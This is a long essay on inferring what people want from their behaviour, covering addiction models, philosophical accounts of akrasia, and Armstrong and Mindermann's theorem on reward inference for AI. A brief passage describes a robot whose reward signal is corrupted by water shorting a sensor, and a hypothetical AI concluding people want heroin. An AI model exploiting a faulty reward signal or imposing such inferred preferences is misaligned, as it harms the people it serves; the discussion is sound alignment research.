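Gul and Pesendorfer object that people can be happier after a change that was bad for them overall. They imagine a government that forces everyone to have a painful operation with a small benefit. Surveys taken after the pain had passed would show people to be happier, because the benefit would remain.

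If the consistent smoker smokes one cigarette a day, she gains 10 from today's cigarette and loses 14 from yesterday's, so an ordinary day is worth −4. When a tax makes her stop, her first day is worth −14, because she still suffers from yesterday's cigarette and gets no new pleasure. Every day after that is worth 0. In a survey a month later, she would report being happier by 4 a day, and so would a present-biased smoker. Yet by the consistent smoker's own discounting, the first day's loss of 10 outweighs all the later gains, which add up to 4 × (0.7 + 0.49 + …) ≈ 9.3.

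The finding is still informative about smokers who don't stop. If most of them stayed in the hot mode and paid more, they should be less happy after a tax rise. The finding is less informative about Gul and Pesendorfer's tempted smoker, whose cravings weaken as he abstains. He may feel better by the time of the survey, but the survey won't record how hard the first weeks were.

An observer who uses these answers to measure welfare has to decide how much weight to give the bad first day relative to the better days that follow. If she weights every day equally, she has already decided that the consistent smoker's impatience is a mistake.

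### Choice or brain disease

Doctors and psychologists also disagree about whether addiction is a choice. The American National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, quoted by Gul and Pesendorfer, calls alcoholism a disease and says the craving for drink can be "as strong as the need for food or water". Those who see addiction as a choice answer that addicts respond to reasons. Many give up drugs in exchange for vouchers, and Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that Americans smoked 34% fewer cigarettes per person eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 warning. That estimate suggests that many smokers care about harm decades away, though those who kept smoking may have cared less.

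Many addicts also recover without treatment. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* calls this a widespread but unexplained part of addiction and notes that Bernheim and Rangel's model doesn't explicitly account for it. The paper extends the model so that, as people get older, they gain less from the drug and become better able to control the impulse to use it. In the extended model, someone can recover by growing out of the malfunction, whereas on the choice account she quits because she has reached an age at which she has more to lose.

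American soldiers who became addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed far less often after they came home than other young male addicts of the time. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that at home they met few of the sights and situations they associated with the drug. Becker and Murphy attribute the soldiers' addiction to the stress of the war, which raised their demand for drugs. In their account, once that stress ended, soldiers who hadn't built up a large enough stock of past consumption would stop. A helper who believed Bernheim and Rangel would tell a recovering addict to move to a new town, while one who believed Becker and Murphy might do more good by finding him a less stressful job. In this case the helper could try both, since neither is likely to do much harm.

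Finding a mechanism in the brain doesn't settle whether addiction is a malfunction, because ordinary choices have brain mechanisms too. To call a mechanism faulty, a researcher needs some account of what it should do. Bernheim and Rangel supply one by comparing what a person does under the influence of a cue with what she would do if she considered everything. They argue that drug use is sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake, and they note that only about 15% of people who try cocaine become addicted within ten years.

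*Picoeconomics of Addiction (2018)* describes the general view behind such theories, in which a more primitive process occasionally disrupts a steady, rational self. This view makes it easier to infer a person's goals, since an observer can treat her calm choices as evidence of what she wants and attribute the rest to the primitive process. But a calm person can also be wrong about what she wants, and philosophers have long asked what to say about an addict who welcomes his craving.

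Bernheim and Rangel retell the case of a man who felt a sudden craving and rushed out of his house to find heroin, knowing that it would be a disaster. He felt that some outside force was driving him. If he had no power to stop, his search for heroin reveals no more about his values than a reflex would. But he had to find a dealer and pay him, which takes planning, and he might have turned back if he had seen a police car. In that case he acted intentionally, and perhaps freely, against his own better judgement.

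## Akrasia and the question of which desire counts

Akrasia, or weakness of will, is freely and intentionally acting against one's own judgement of what is best. The man who rushed out for heroin may be an example, if he could have turned back. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a less dramatic example in 1979. Sam is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, although he needs to get up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he is drinking even though he thinks it would be best to abstain.

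The judgement has to cover everything Sam considers relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), which retells his story, also describes Jimmy, who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal although he knows the cereal is healthier. Jimmy is akratic only if he thinks he should have the cereal, all things considered. If he thinks the mousse is the better dessert overall, his choice matches his judgement.

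Unlike the people in the earlier examples, Sam has two conflicting rankings at the same moment, one in his judgement and one in what he does. The naive gym member changes her mind, so when she skips a visit she prefers to stay at home, and the child who doubts the adult's promise does what she thinks best. If the reward function R records Sam's judgement, his planner has a fault that makes him choose the option he judges worse. If R records whatever moves him to act, his planner works perfectly and his judgement is just an opinion. Economists' models of temptation put both rankings into one formula, but Sam's friend still has to pick one. She should take the bottle away if she picks his judgement, and leave it on the table if she picks what moves him to act.

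### Whether anyone really does this

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that anyone who believes a better course is open to him will take it. He explains apparent exceptions as errors of measurement, in which a pleasure close at hand looks larger than it is, as nearby objects do. On this view, Sam must think at this moment that the next glass is worth it.

The twentieth-century moral philosopher R. M. Hare reached the same conclusion. He argued that a judgement about what one ought to do can guide conduct, as it is meant to, only if it answers the question "What shall I do?" The answer has to be a command to oneself, such as "Let me stop drinking", and sincerely accepting a command means obeying it if one can. So if Sam can stop drinking and doesn't, he doesn't really judge that he ought to. Hare allowed two explanations of what Sam says. Sam may be unable to stop, or he may mean only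 that most people would tell him to. Caplan's suspicion that alcoholics voice regret to avoid blame is close to the second explanation.

Hare thinks that if Sam was able to stop drinking but didn't, it follows that he judged drinking best. This is stronger than saying that actions are good evidence of judgement. An observer who agrees with Hare can therefore work out Sam's judgement from his behaviour, and has only one ranking to find.

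Some cases surely fit Hare's explanations, but J. L. Austin described one that doesn't seem to. At a college dinner, he takes two segments of an ice-cream dessert that was divided into one segment per person. He doesn't lose control or snatch at the food, and he wrote that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

Hare thought the alternative to his view was worse. If judgements about what is best had no special connection with action, thinking one act best and doing another would be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest in the area and picking up a different one. Sam's friend would then have no reason to treat his judgement as a sign of what he wants. To side with Sam's judgement, she needs a connection strong enough to make it count as a want, but loose enough that he can act against it.

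Aristotle's account in the *Nicomachean Ethics* allows for this. He objected that Socrates contradicted plain facts, but *Freedom and Temptation* notes that he also accepted the Socratic doctrine to some degree. Aristotle compares akratic people to people who are asleep or drunk, who have knowledge but can't use it. A drunk man can recite a proof without following it. Some akratic people act before deliberating, while others deliberate but don't keep to their decision.

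Aristotle contrasts the akratic man with the self-indulgent man, who thinks it right to pursue whatever pleasure is in front of him. The two might drink the same amount on the same evening, but only the akratic man regrets it afterwards. An observer who follows Aristotle can therefore infer little from the drinking itself. She should wait to see whether the man regrets it, and then she must decide whether the regret is sincere.

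### Davidson's three principles

Donald Davidson, in "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), thought it certain that akrasia happens. He traced the temptation to deny it to two plausible principles, which seem inconsistent with a third:

1. If someone wants to do *x* more than *y*, and believes she is free to do either, she will intentionally do *x* if she intentionally does either.
2. If she judges that *x* would be better than *y*, she wants to do *x* more than *y*.
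3. People sometimes intentionally do *y* while believing that they could do *x* and judging that, all things considered, *x* would be better.

Let *x* be stopping and *y* be drinking another glass. By the second principle, Sam's judgement means that he wants to stop more than he wants to drink. By the first, he will stop if he intentionally does either, but he drinks instead.

Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered". The Stanford Encyclopedia explains it with the detective Hercule Poirot, who finds that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard. He has not yet concluded that Mustard did it, and may want more evidence first. Sam has likewise judged that stopping is better *in the light of his reasons*, but he hasn't drawn the flat conclusion that stopping is better. The second principle covers only flat conclusions, so all three principles can be true.

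Sam doesn't contradict any of his beliefs, but Davidson still considers him irrational for breaking what he calls the principle of continence, which tells people to do what is best given all the reasons available to them. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a woman who eats cake because it is delicious and leaves out of her reasoning its effect on her health, which matters more.

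On Davidson's account, an observer can infer from Sam's drinking that his desire to stop was no stronger than his desire to drink, but she can't infer what he thinks his reasons support. She could therefore take either his desire or his judgement as his preference. Davidson's criticism of Sam gives her some reason to choose the judgement, because Sam himself sees no adequate reason to drink.

Sam is a problem for Davidson because he says flatly that it would be best to abstain, and he doesn't seem to be waiting for more evidence. Davidson has to say that Sam hasn't really drawn that conclusion, which is uncomfortably close to what Hare says about him.

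Alfred Mele avoids this by giving up the second principle. He thinks the strength of a want can differ from how highly the person rates its object, for instance because the reward is near. Suppose another glass is worth 10 to Sam and a clear head in eight hours is worth 30. Sam counts both values in full when he judges what is best, so he judges that he should stop. If the strength of his wants is discounted hyperbolically with k = 1 per hour, his want for a clear head has a strength of only 30/(1 + 8) ≈ 3.3, so he drinks. Unlike the naive gym member, he knows throughout that he is making a mistake.

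In this example, Sam's judgement and motivation start from the same values, so akrasia is just a bias he is aware of. But the more his motivation differs from his judgement, the more it looks like a force acting on him, and the less clear it is that he drinks freely.

### Giving up a resolution

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that weakness of will is a failure to keep a resolution, rather than a conflict with one's judgement. For Holton, a resolution is an intention formed to resist inclinations one expects to have. Suppose a woman resolves on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday, because she knows she will feel lazy. She is weak-willed if she stays on the sofa because she feels lazy, but not if she misses the run because she has broken her leg. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* quotes Holton's definition, which requires an "unreasonable revision" of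 the resolution in response to those inclinations.

A man who is convinced he should give up meat, but cheerfully admits he never will, is akratic but not weak-willed in Holton's sense. If he has vowed several times to give it up and relented whenever he saw a steak, he is both. Holton first presented his account as what ordinary people mean by weakness of will. He and May later ran experiments, reported in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, and concluded that the everyday idea is looser and that several factors affect whether people apply it.

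On Holton's account, an observer would look for Sam's goal in what he decided before he started drinking. If Sam resolved that afternoon to have one glass, the resolution shows what he was trying to protect. His judgement while drinking may be less reliable. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) reports Holton's belief that temptation often changes judgement too, so by the third glass Sam might sincerely say that the morning will be fine. *Reconsidering Resolutions* objects that temptation could weaken a resolution in the same way. That may explain why resolutions fail, but it doesn't make Sam's resolution worse evidence of what he wanted that afternoon.

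The observer must also decide whether the person was unreasonable to give up his resolution, and Holton holds that no purely descriptive test can settle this. The observer needs a normative assumption about what counts as an error or a real preference, and behaviour cannot establish that assumption. Holton imagines someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like. If he drinks after one day, he fails at something he set out to do, but a friend who locked up the taps would not be helping him.

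### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) describes addicts with the same craving for a drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it, but he always gives in and takes the drug. The willing addict also takes it, but he is pleased with his craving and would try to revive it if it began to fade.

Frankfurt distinguishes the unwilling addict from the willing one by their second-order volitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take the drug. A second-order volition is a desire to be moved to act by a particular first-order desire. The unwilling addict wants to be moved by his desire to abstain, while the willing addict wants to be moved by his craving. Frankfurt adds a third addict, the wanton, who has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which desire moves him. According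 to notes from Pomona College, the unwilling addict lacks free will on this account because his will isn't the one he wants to have.

The unwilling addict would welcome treatment, while the willing one would resent it and might prefer a safer supply. With the wanton, a helper can side only with whichever desire is stronger. An observer can't tell the three apart by watching them take the drug. Even with the willing addict, an observer who inferred from his drug-taking that he approved of it would be right only by luck, since, as Scanlon observes, it is only a coincidence that he acts on a desire he wants to act on.

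Caplan's drinkers who would press a button to remove their craving resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Unlike Caplan, Frankfurt would treat their wish to lose the craving as more truly their own than the craving itself, so he needs to explain why that wish should have this authority.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argues that a second-order volition can't settle which desire counts, because it is itself a desire and only adds another one to the conflict. The addict could be a wanton about his second-order volitions, not caring which of them wins, and a third-order desire would raise the same question again. Frankfurt saw this problem and replied that a person can commit himself decisively to one of his desires, which leaves no room for questions about higher orders. Watson thinks this reply either stops the series arbitrarily or makes commitment the important idea. If commitment is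 what matters, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, without first forming desires about their desires.

### Valuing and wanting

Watson instead distinguishes what a person wants from what he values. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He places no value at all on injuring her, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. In other cases a person does value what he wants, but wants it more strongly than the value he places on it warrants.

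Watson also compares two men who abstain from sex. The first sees some good in sex but thinks celibacy would make his life more fulfilling, so abstaining is a loss for him. The second thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no loss in abstaining. A reward function for the first man would give sex a positive value and celibacy a higher one. A reward function for the second would give sex no positive value, however strongly he desired it. Yet the two men could behave identically. Alexander's drinker, with his urge of strength 200, raised the same difficulty.

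Watson describes two systems inside a person. The valuational system, together with his factual beliefs, produces his judgements about what to do, all things considered. The motivational system is whatever moves him to act. A person acts freely when his values determine what he does, but appetites and emotions don't depend on judgement, so they can move him to act against it. His values are the aims and principles he would set out, when calm and not deceiving himself, as defining a good and defensible life. This gives judgement the authority that Frankfurt couldn't explain, because a person can reject some of his values only on the basis of his other values.

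This doesn't mean that a helper should oppose the appetites. Most people value eating partly because they enjoy satisfying their hunger, and Watson thinks they would lose something if tasteless capsules took that enjoyment away. A helper who supplied the capsules because he thought hunger was a blind urge would misunderstand what these people value.

Watson concedes that "it will not be easy to draw this distinction in behavioral terms". Someone who wants to eat may be hungry, want nourishment or enjoy food, and the eating looks the same in each case. But if a supposed value never inclined someone to act, even in suitable circumstances, he wouldn't really hold it. What people say is also uncertain evidence, because a strong desire can briefly change what they think worthwhile. Like Holton, Watson would have the observer ask Sam on another day.

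Upbringing can also make a person's values hard to infer. A man may be reluctant to divorce because he learned as a child that it is wicked, although he now sees no reason to stay married. Watson says that the man doesn't value staying married, even though he feels guilty about divorce and talks about it in moral terms. An observer who took guilt as a sign of a person's values would wrongly infer that he does.

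### When the judgement is the mistake

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, discusses a boy whose upbringing has shaped his sincere judgements. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is rafting down the Mississippi with his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him, because he feels that he is helping to rob Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. When Jim says he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them, Huck is horrified. He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once feels "light as a feather".

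Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Huck feels sick but keeps going. Then two men hunting runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't get the words out. He says, "He's white," and goes back to the raft ashamed of his weakness.

Bennett points out that Huck's reasons all favour turning Jim in. Huck has only a feeling against it, which he never develops into an argument that slavery is wrong. A helper who always sided with considered judgement would have helped him find the courage to turn Jim in, sending Jim back to slavery. Huck might even have welcomed a commitment device, since he had resolved to do it and expected to follow through.

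Bennett thinks people should use their sympathies to test their principles, but he wouldn't give sympathy "a blank cheque". He describes a mother whose sick child clings to her and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. Out of sympathy she wants to hold on to him, though she judges that she should let go. Huck has the same kind of conflict, but most people would side with his feeling and with the mother's judgement. A rule that always favours feeling, or always favours judgement, will therefore give the wrong answer in one of the two cases.

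In an example from Nomy Arpaly, Emily has always thought it best to take a doctorate in chemistry. She grows restless and sad, but each time she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to continue. Her talents don't suit the work, and the people who thrive on the programme are very unlike her. One day she quits on impulse, still believing that she ought to stay. Arpaly argues that Emily acts rationally, because quitting fits more of her beliefs and desires than staying does. A person's best judgement, Arpaly writes, "is just another belief". *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes her stronger claim that following it can sometimes be much more irrational than acting against it.

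Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily has still reasoned badly, since she ignored her own conclusion. They may be right, but her flawed reasoning is no reason for a friend to persuade her to return to the laboratory. If she had put down a large deposit that she would lose by leaving, it would be good evidence of her judgement, like the drinker's payment to Beeminder, but it would also help to keep her in the wrong career.

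Emily's case is a better test than Huck's of how to infer a preference, because a helper could refuse, for Jim's sake, to turn him in without any view about what Huck really wants. Readers who side with Huck's feeling may be condemning slavery more than interpreting Huck. In Emily's case nobody else has much at stake, and it still seems wrong to hold her to her judgement.

Arpaly doesn't advise anyone to act against her best judgement. *acting rationally* (2019) explains that someone who decided she had better do so would only have changed her judgement. An outside helper could decide that Emily's judgement is wrong while Emily still holds it, but the helper may then substitute her own opinion for Emily's. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, offer a standard for praise and blame based on the person's own attitudes. They ask how deep the beliefs and desires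 behind an act are, and how little they conflict with the person's other deep attitudes. A helper could use the same standard to infer preferences, but she would have to know a great deal about Emily, and she couldn't learn enough from one impulsive resignation.

Some philosophers doubt that Huck is akratic. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, cites Twain's description of the episode as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". Holton thinks Huck partly recognises his loyalty to Jim as moral, so his conscience isn't his only moral guide. Arpaly has replied that her argument doesn't depend on reading Twain correctly. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* argues that Huck lacks the motivation to betray Jim because of his sense of who he is. If so, his inability to betray Jim is more informative than an addict's inability, because it comes from what he cares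 about.

Neoptolemus, the other name in that title, comes from an example of Aristotle's. In a play by Sophocles, Odysseus persuades him to deceive a wounded man, but he can't go through with it. Aristotle doesn't call Neoptolemus akratic, because he abandoned his resolution for the sake of something noble. The table applies each account to Huck's lie.

| Account | What happened when Huck lied | Preference it assigns to him |
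|---|---|---|
| Socrates and Hare | If he could have told the truth, he judged it best to lie | To protect Jim |
| Aristotle | He dropped a bad resolution for a noble motive, like Neoptolemus | To protect Jim |
| Davidson | His reasons favoured telling, but he didn't want to tell more than he wanted to lie | To turn Jim in, if his reasons decide; to protect Jim, if the act does |
| Holton on resolutions | He gave up a resolution to tell | To turn Jim in, but only if he should have kept the resolution |
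| Frankfurt | He wanted his conscience to move him, and it didn't | To turn Jim in |
| Watson | He acted against principles he would have defended when calm | To turn Jim in, unless those principles were only habits from his upbringing |
| Arpaly | His friendship fitted more of what he believed and wanted than his judgement did | To protect Jim |

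## Why more observation cannot settle the question

Philosophers disagree about what Huck wanted even though they have all read the same novel. An observer of a living person can gather more evidence by watching for longer, asking questions and changing the circumstances. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to leave only one account of what the person wants.

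The argument starts with an observer who already knows the person's whole policy, so she can predict what the person would do in any situation, including experiments that nobody has run. She also knows what the person would say, because answering a question is an action too. A situation can include everything that has happened to the person so far, so the policy covers someone who learns and changes. Watching for longer would teach this observer nothing, because she could already predict everything she would see.

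### Any preference fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore its input and produce that policy for every reward function, including the chosen one.

The policy doesn't rule out many planners either. A planner remains possible if it would produce the observed behaviour under at least one reward function.

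The proof can feel like a trick, since a planner that ignores rewards is hardly a serious account of anyone. But an observer who dismisses it is relying on a view about which planners are plausible. To work out how well a reward function R explains a policy, she has to average over planners:

P(policy | R) = Σ P(policy | p, R) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners p. The last term is her prior probability for each planner, and without it the formula has no value.

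Experiments don't remove the need for this term. The observer could use the confirmation step, which stopped the shopper's automatic slips, to work out how often she slipped, but only because the observer had already ruled out planners with anything other than slips and Boltzmann errors. If the shopper chooses A less often once the step is in place, she may have been slipping before, or the step itself may have put her off A.

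Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with two more familiar kinds of ambiguity. The choice of scale for rewards is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. When several reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, an observer can separate them by watching the person in enough other environments, provided the person always acts optimally. If the person makes mistakes of an unknown kind, new environments may not help. Skalse and Abate's result on hyperbolic discounting applies to an observer who knows the planner, but the observer here doesn't know it.

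### Five explanations of one smoker

Suppose friends offer Nora a cigarette every evening. She always refuses at home and always smokes at the bar. She can only refuse or smoke, and each evening's choice has no effect on later ones. The table lists five explanations of her behaviour and the rewards for refusing and smoking under each.

| Explanation | Home: refuse, smoke | Bar: refuse, smoke | What a helper should do |
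|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers not to smoke, but gives in at the bar | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Keep cigarettes away from her at the bar |
| She prefers to smoke, but wrongly holds back at home | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Get her to smoke at home |
| She acts without regard to rewards, and wants nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Nothing |
| She is perfectly rational, and wants exactly what she does | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Leave her alone |
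| She is perfectly anti-rational, and wants the reverse of what she does | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Get her to smoke at home and refuse at the bar |

Every row produces the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three planner-reward pairs degenerate. In the third row, the planner contains the whole policy and the reward function is blank. In the fourth and fifth, the planner picks the action with the highest or lowest reward, and the reward function encodes the policy as numerical rewards.

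The second row comes from the first by reversing both the planner and the reward function. The reverse of a planner p, written −p, does with any reward function what p would do with the opposite one, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Applied to the opposite reward function, it gives

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

which is the original policy. The two reversals cancel, as two minus signs do. This works for any planner and any reward function, so every explanation of someone's behaviour has a counterpart in which the person wants the opposite.

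Nora's counterpart is not very strange. A friend might describe a woman this way if her strict upbringing still inhibits her at home but not when she is out.

### How badly a helper could do

Regret is the difference between the reward a person could have had and the reward she gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies a different problem. In that problem, a robot receives a reward signal that may be faulty. It finds that standing in the shower gives the highest possible signal, either because that is what its owners want or because the water has short-circuited a sensor. If it distrusts the shower signal and bakes cakes instead, the signal for cakes might be the faulty one.

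To see how the bound works, suppose a helper can decide whether Nora smokes on each of the next ten evenings. Her reward may be 1 for each evening without a cigarette, or 1 for each evening with one. If the helper arranges *n* smoke-free evenings, her total falls short of the maximum by 10 − *n* in the first case and by *n* in the second. The two shortfalls always add up to 10, which is the most she could lose, so at least one of them must be 5 or more.

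Everitt and colleagues prove the general result in the same way, by pairing each reward function with its reverse. For any policy the helper follows, the person loses at least half of the maximum possible loss under some reward function. Splitting the evenings equally is the safest choice for Nora, and she loses 5 in either case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, in which the best a policy can do is alternate between them, losing half the attainable value.

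The bound describes the worst case, assuming that every reward function is possible. A helper who is 99% sure that Nora wants to quit can keep all cigarettes away from her with an expected loss of only 0.1. This confidence may be reasonable, but the theorem implies that it can't have come from Nora's behaviour alone.

The bound was also not new. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's NeurIPS 2018 paper pointed out that an unknown planner plays the same role as an unknown fault in the robot's signal. The reviewer thought that carrying the theorem over took little work, and advised emphasising the argument about simplicity more. Everitt and colleagues had called their own theorem unsurprising, since a signal that could be faulty in any way has no connection to the true reward.

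### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists face a similar problem whenever they draw a curve through data, because infinitely many curves pass through the same points. They usually choose a simple one, following Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. An observer might hope that the same principle would favour the sensible explanation of Nora's behaviour over the odd ones.

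Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

1. Take any planner and reward function that fit the policy, including the sensible pair. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, and the instruction to do this is short. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the pair.
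2. A few extra lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the perfectly rational one, they say "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest".
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

If the sensible pair took a million bits to write down and the extra lines took 200, the degenerate pairs would take at most 1,000,200 bits, and might take far fewer.

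Any pair and its reverse are also close in complexity, because they differ only by a minus sign in each half. For example, a program that maximises profit is about as long as one that minimises loss. So even an observer who had excluded the degenerate pairs couldn't use simplicity to decide whether Nora wants to quit or to smoke.

She might also assume that people get what they want more often than not. This rules out the anti-rational explanation, but it oddly makes the choice between the first two depend on where Nora spends her evenings. If Nora spends most of them at home, the assumption implies that she prefers not to smoke, and if she spends most of them at the bar, it implies that she prefers to smoke.

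Other measures of simplicity face much the same difficulty. If a program's running time counts as well as its length, the perfectly rational planner is at a disadvantage, because it has to call the policy once for every available action before picking one. But the planner that ignores rewards calls the policy only once, so it stays as simple as before. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the rational and anti-rational pairs also become fast if a planner can read the reward function's code and take a shortcut.

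Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, since one of the two is almost empty in each degenerate pair. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still combine those pairs, for example by treating Nora as indifferent at home and perfectly rational at the bar. Armstrong and Mindermann note that most proposals of this kind come from a wish to escape the theorem, with no independent reason to think that planners and rewards are equally complex.

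### What depends on the description language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible explanation of Nora's behaviour and every other explanation takes millions of symbols. In that language, the simplest explanation would be the correct one. The designer would have to know the correct explanation already, but no accepted definition of a reasonable language excludes such a language.

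Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results about simplicity only for languages in which the extra lines are short. The requirement is mild because most programming languages can express "pick the highest" in a few lines. But "short" has no exact limit, and small differences in length matter under the standard simplicity prior, which halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. If one explanation of Nora's behaviour is 20 bits longer than the opposite explanation, it starts out about a million times less likely, and a different language could reverse those odds.

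A NeurIPS reviewer raised a related objection, that the proofs in the submitted version relied on a constant with no upper limit. If the constant was large, the degenerate pairs were only some of an enormous number of fairly simple pairs. The reviewer expected the central claim to hold but wanted more rigorous support for it.

### Whether the sensible explanation is complex

These proofs show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex, and they argue for this informally because a precise definition of "sensible" would already solve most of the problem.

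Their first argument is that human error is complicated. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The sensible planner must include this tendency to be swayed by irrelevant numbers, and must also specify how strong it is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The second argument is that the sensible pair contains information that isn't in the policy, because judgements about what counts as an error vary. Researchers comparing Americans and Indians found systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions in a survey can also affect what people say they value. A description of Nora's errors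 would therefore depend on who judged her and how they were asked.

Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this failure indicative, but not proof.

The first argument is weaker than it looks. It shows that the sensible pair is complex, but Nora's full policy is also extremely complex, and only the difference between them matters. Suppose her brain stored a reward function and applied a planner to it. The shortest program that reproduced her behaviour might do the same, in which case the sensible pair would be about as simple as any. Physics also has degenerate explanations, such as a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, but they don't worry physicists because the real laws are so much shorter.

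The second argument is a better answer to this. The sensible pair reproduces Nora's behaviour and also specifies which of her acts are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Unless a short calculation could extract this information from her behaviour, the sensible pair has to be longer than the policy. The reviewer who had doubted this claim found the explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

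Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity doesn't settle which pair is right. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate pairs and its own reverse, so choosing between them would depend on a few bits and on the language used to describe them.

### Theories that predict the same thing

Scientific theories can also fit all possible evidence equally well. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour one theory over the other. Most people would reject the angels as an unnecessary complication, but an engineer who believed in them would put a satellite into the same orbit as one who did not.

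The five explanations of Nora also predict the same behaviour in every situation, but they call for different actions from a helper. A reader's comment on the follow-up gives a more alarming example. An AI system might infer that people drink coffee because of some limitation, not because they really want it. It could equally infer that people want heroin and avoid it by mistake, since someone who tried heroin would then behave as if they wanted it. Either theory fits everything people do if it is paired with a suitable model of error.

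Another comment adds an exception for physics. Someone who cared about the welfare of angels might act differently if she believed they existed. Her belief would then matter, as a helper's beliefs about Nora's preferences do, because what counts as a good result depends on it.

### The link to Hume

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought". David Hume argued that nobody can conclude what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, a person's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought". The extra assumption, which they call normative, is about her planner.

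The comparison with Hume fits some parts of the problem better than others. Calling Nora's evening at the bar a mistake is a judgement about how she ought to have acted by her own standards. But whether she has a craving, or would feel relieved to lose it, seems to be a fact about her. If such facts could settle what she wants, the gap would be between her behaviour and her mind, and Hume's argument wouldn't apply. The dispute over akrasia suggests that they can't settle everything, since Frankfurt and Watson could agree on every feeling an addict has and still disagree about which feelings count towards what the addict wants.

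*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a similar distinction using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which people treat something as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict it. They take what the essay calls the preference stance to find out what someone wants so that they can help satisfy it. Someone who takes the intentional stance can check it against what happens next. But two people who took different preference stances towards Nora could both predict her perfectly, so checking their predictions would not show which of them was wrong.

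### Christiano's easy problem

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines an observer who has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer's task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version because real observers have much less data and computing power, and he thinks researchers have made very little progress on it.

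Christiano's standard is less strict than a worst-case bound, since a rough answer would do. But the usual method of choosing the model that predicts more accurately no longer works. A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces everything she does, including her mistakes. A system meant to do better than she does must keep some parts of her behaviour and discard others. Only a model of her errors can specify which, so Christiano calls that model "the main affair".

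This also answers another NeurIPS reviewer, who objected that observers usually infer a reward function in order to copy someone who is good at a task, and that existing methods do this well enough even when they don't recover the true reward. Christiano agrees that inferring goals is a powerful way to match an expert. He also thinks it works in narrow areas, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of error is roughly right. He doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company, where the system would need to improve on what people do and their mistakes are harder to separate from their aims.

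Christiano expects that describing how people fall short of rationally pursuing fixed goals would be about as hard as describing their behaviour completely. He describes human decisions as the product of a complicated mess of interacting processes. Progress in cognitive science might provide an answer, but he thinks it will more likely show that the question wasn't well defined.

The same reviewer complained that Armstrong and Mindermann's paper contains no experiments with people. The theorems hold for any behaviour, so the lack of experiments doesn't affect them. The complaint is a fairer criticism of the claim that sensible explanations are complex, because that claim depends on what human errors are like.

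### People already agree about many mistakes

People often agree about when another person has made a mistake. If someone pushes a door marked "pull", nobody concludes that she wanted to push a door that wouldn't open. This seems to count against the theorem, because people who make such judgements have seen only behaviour.

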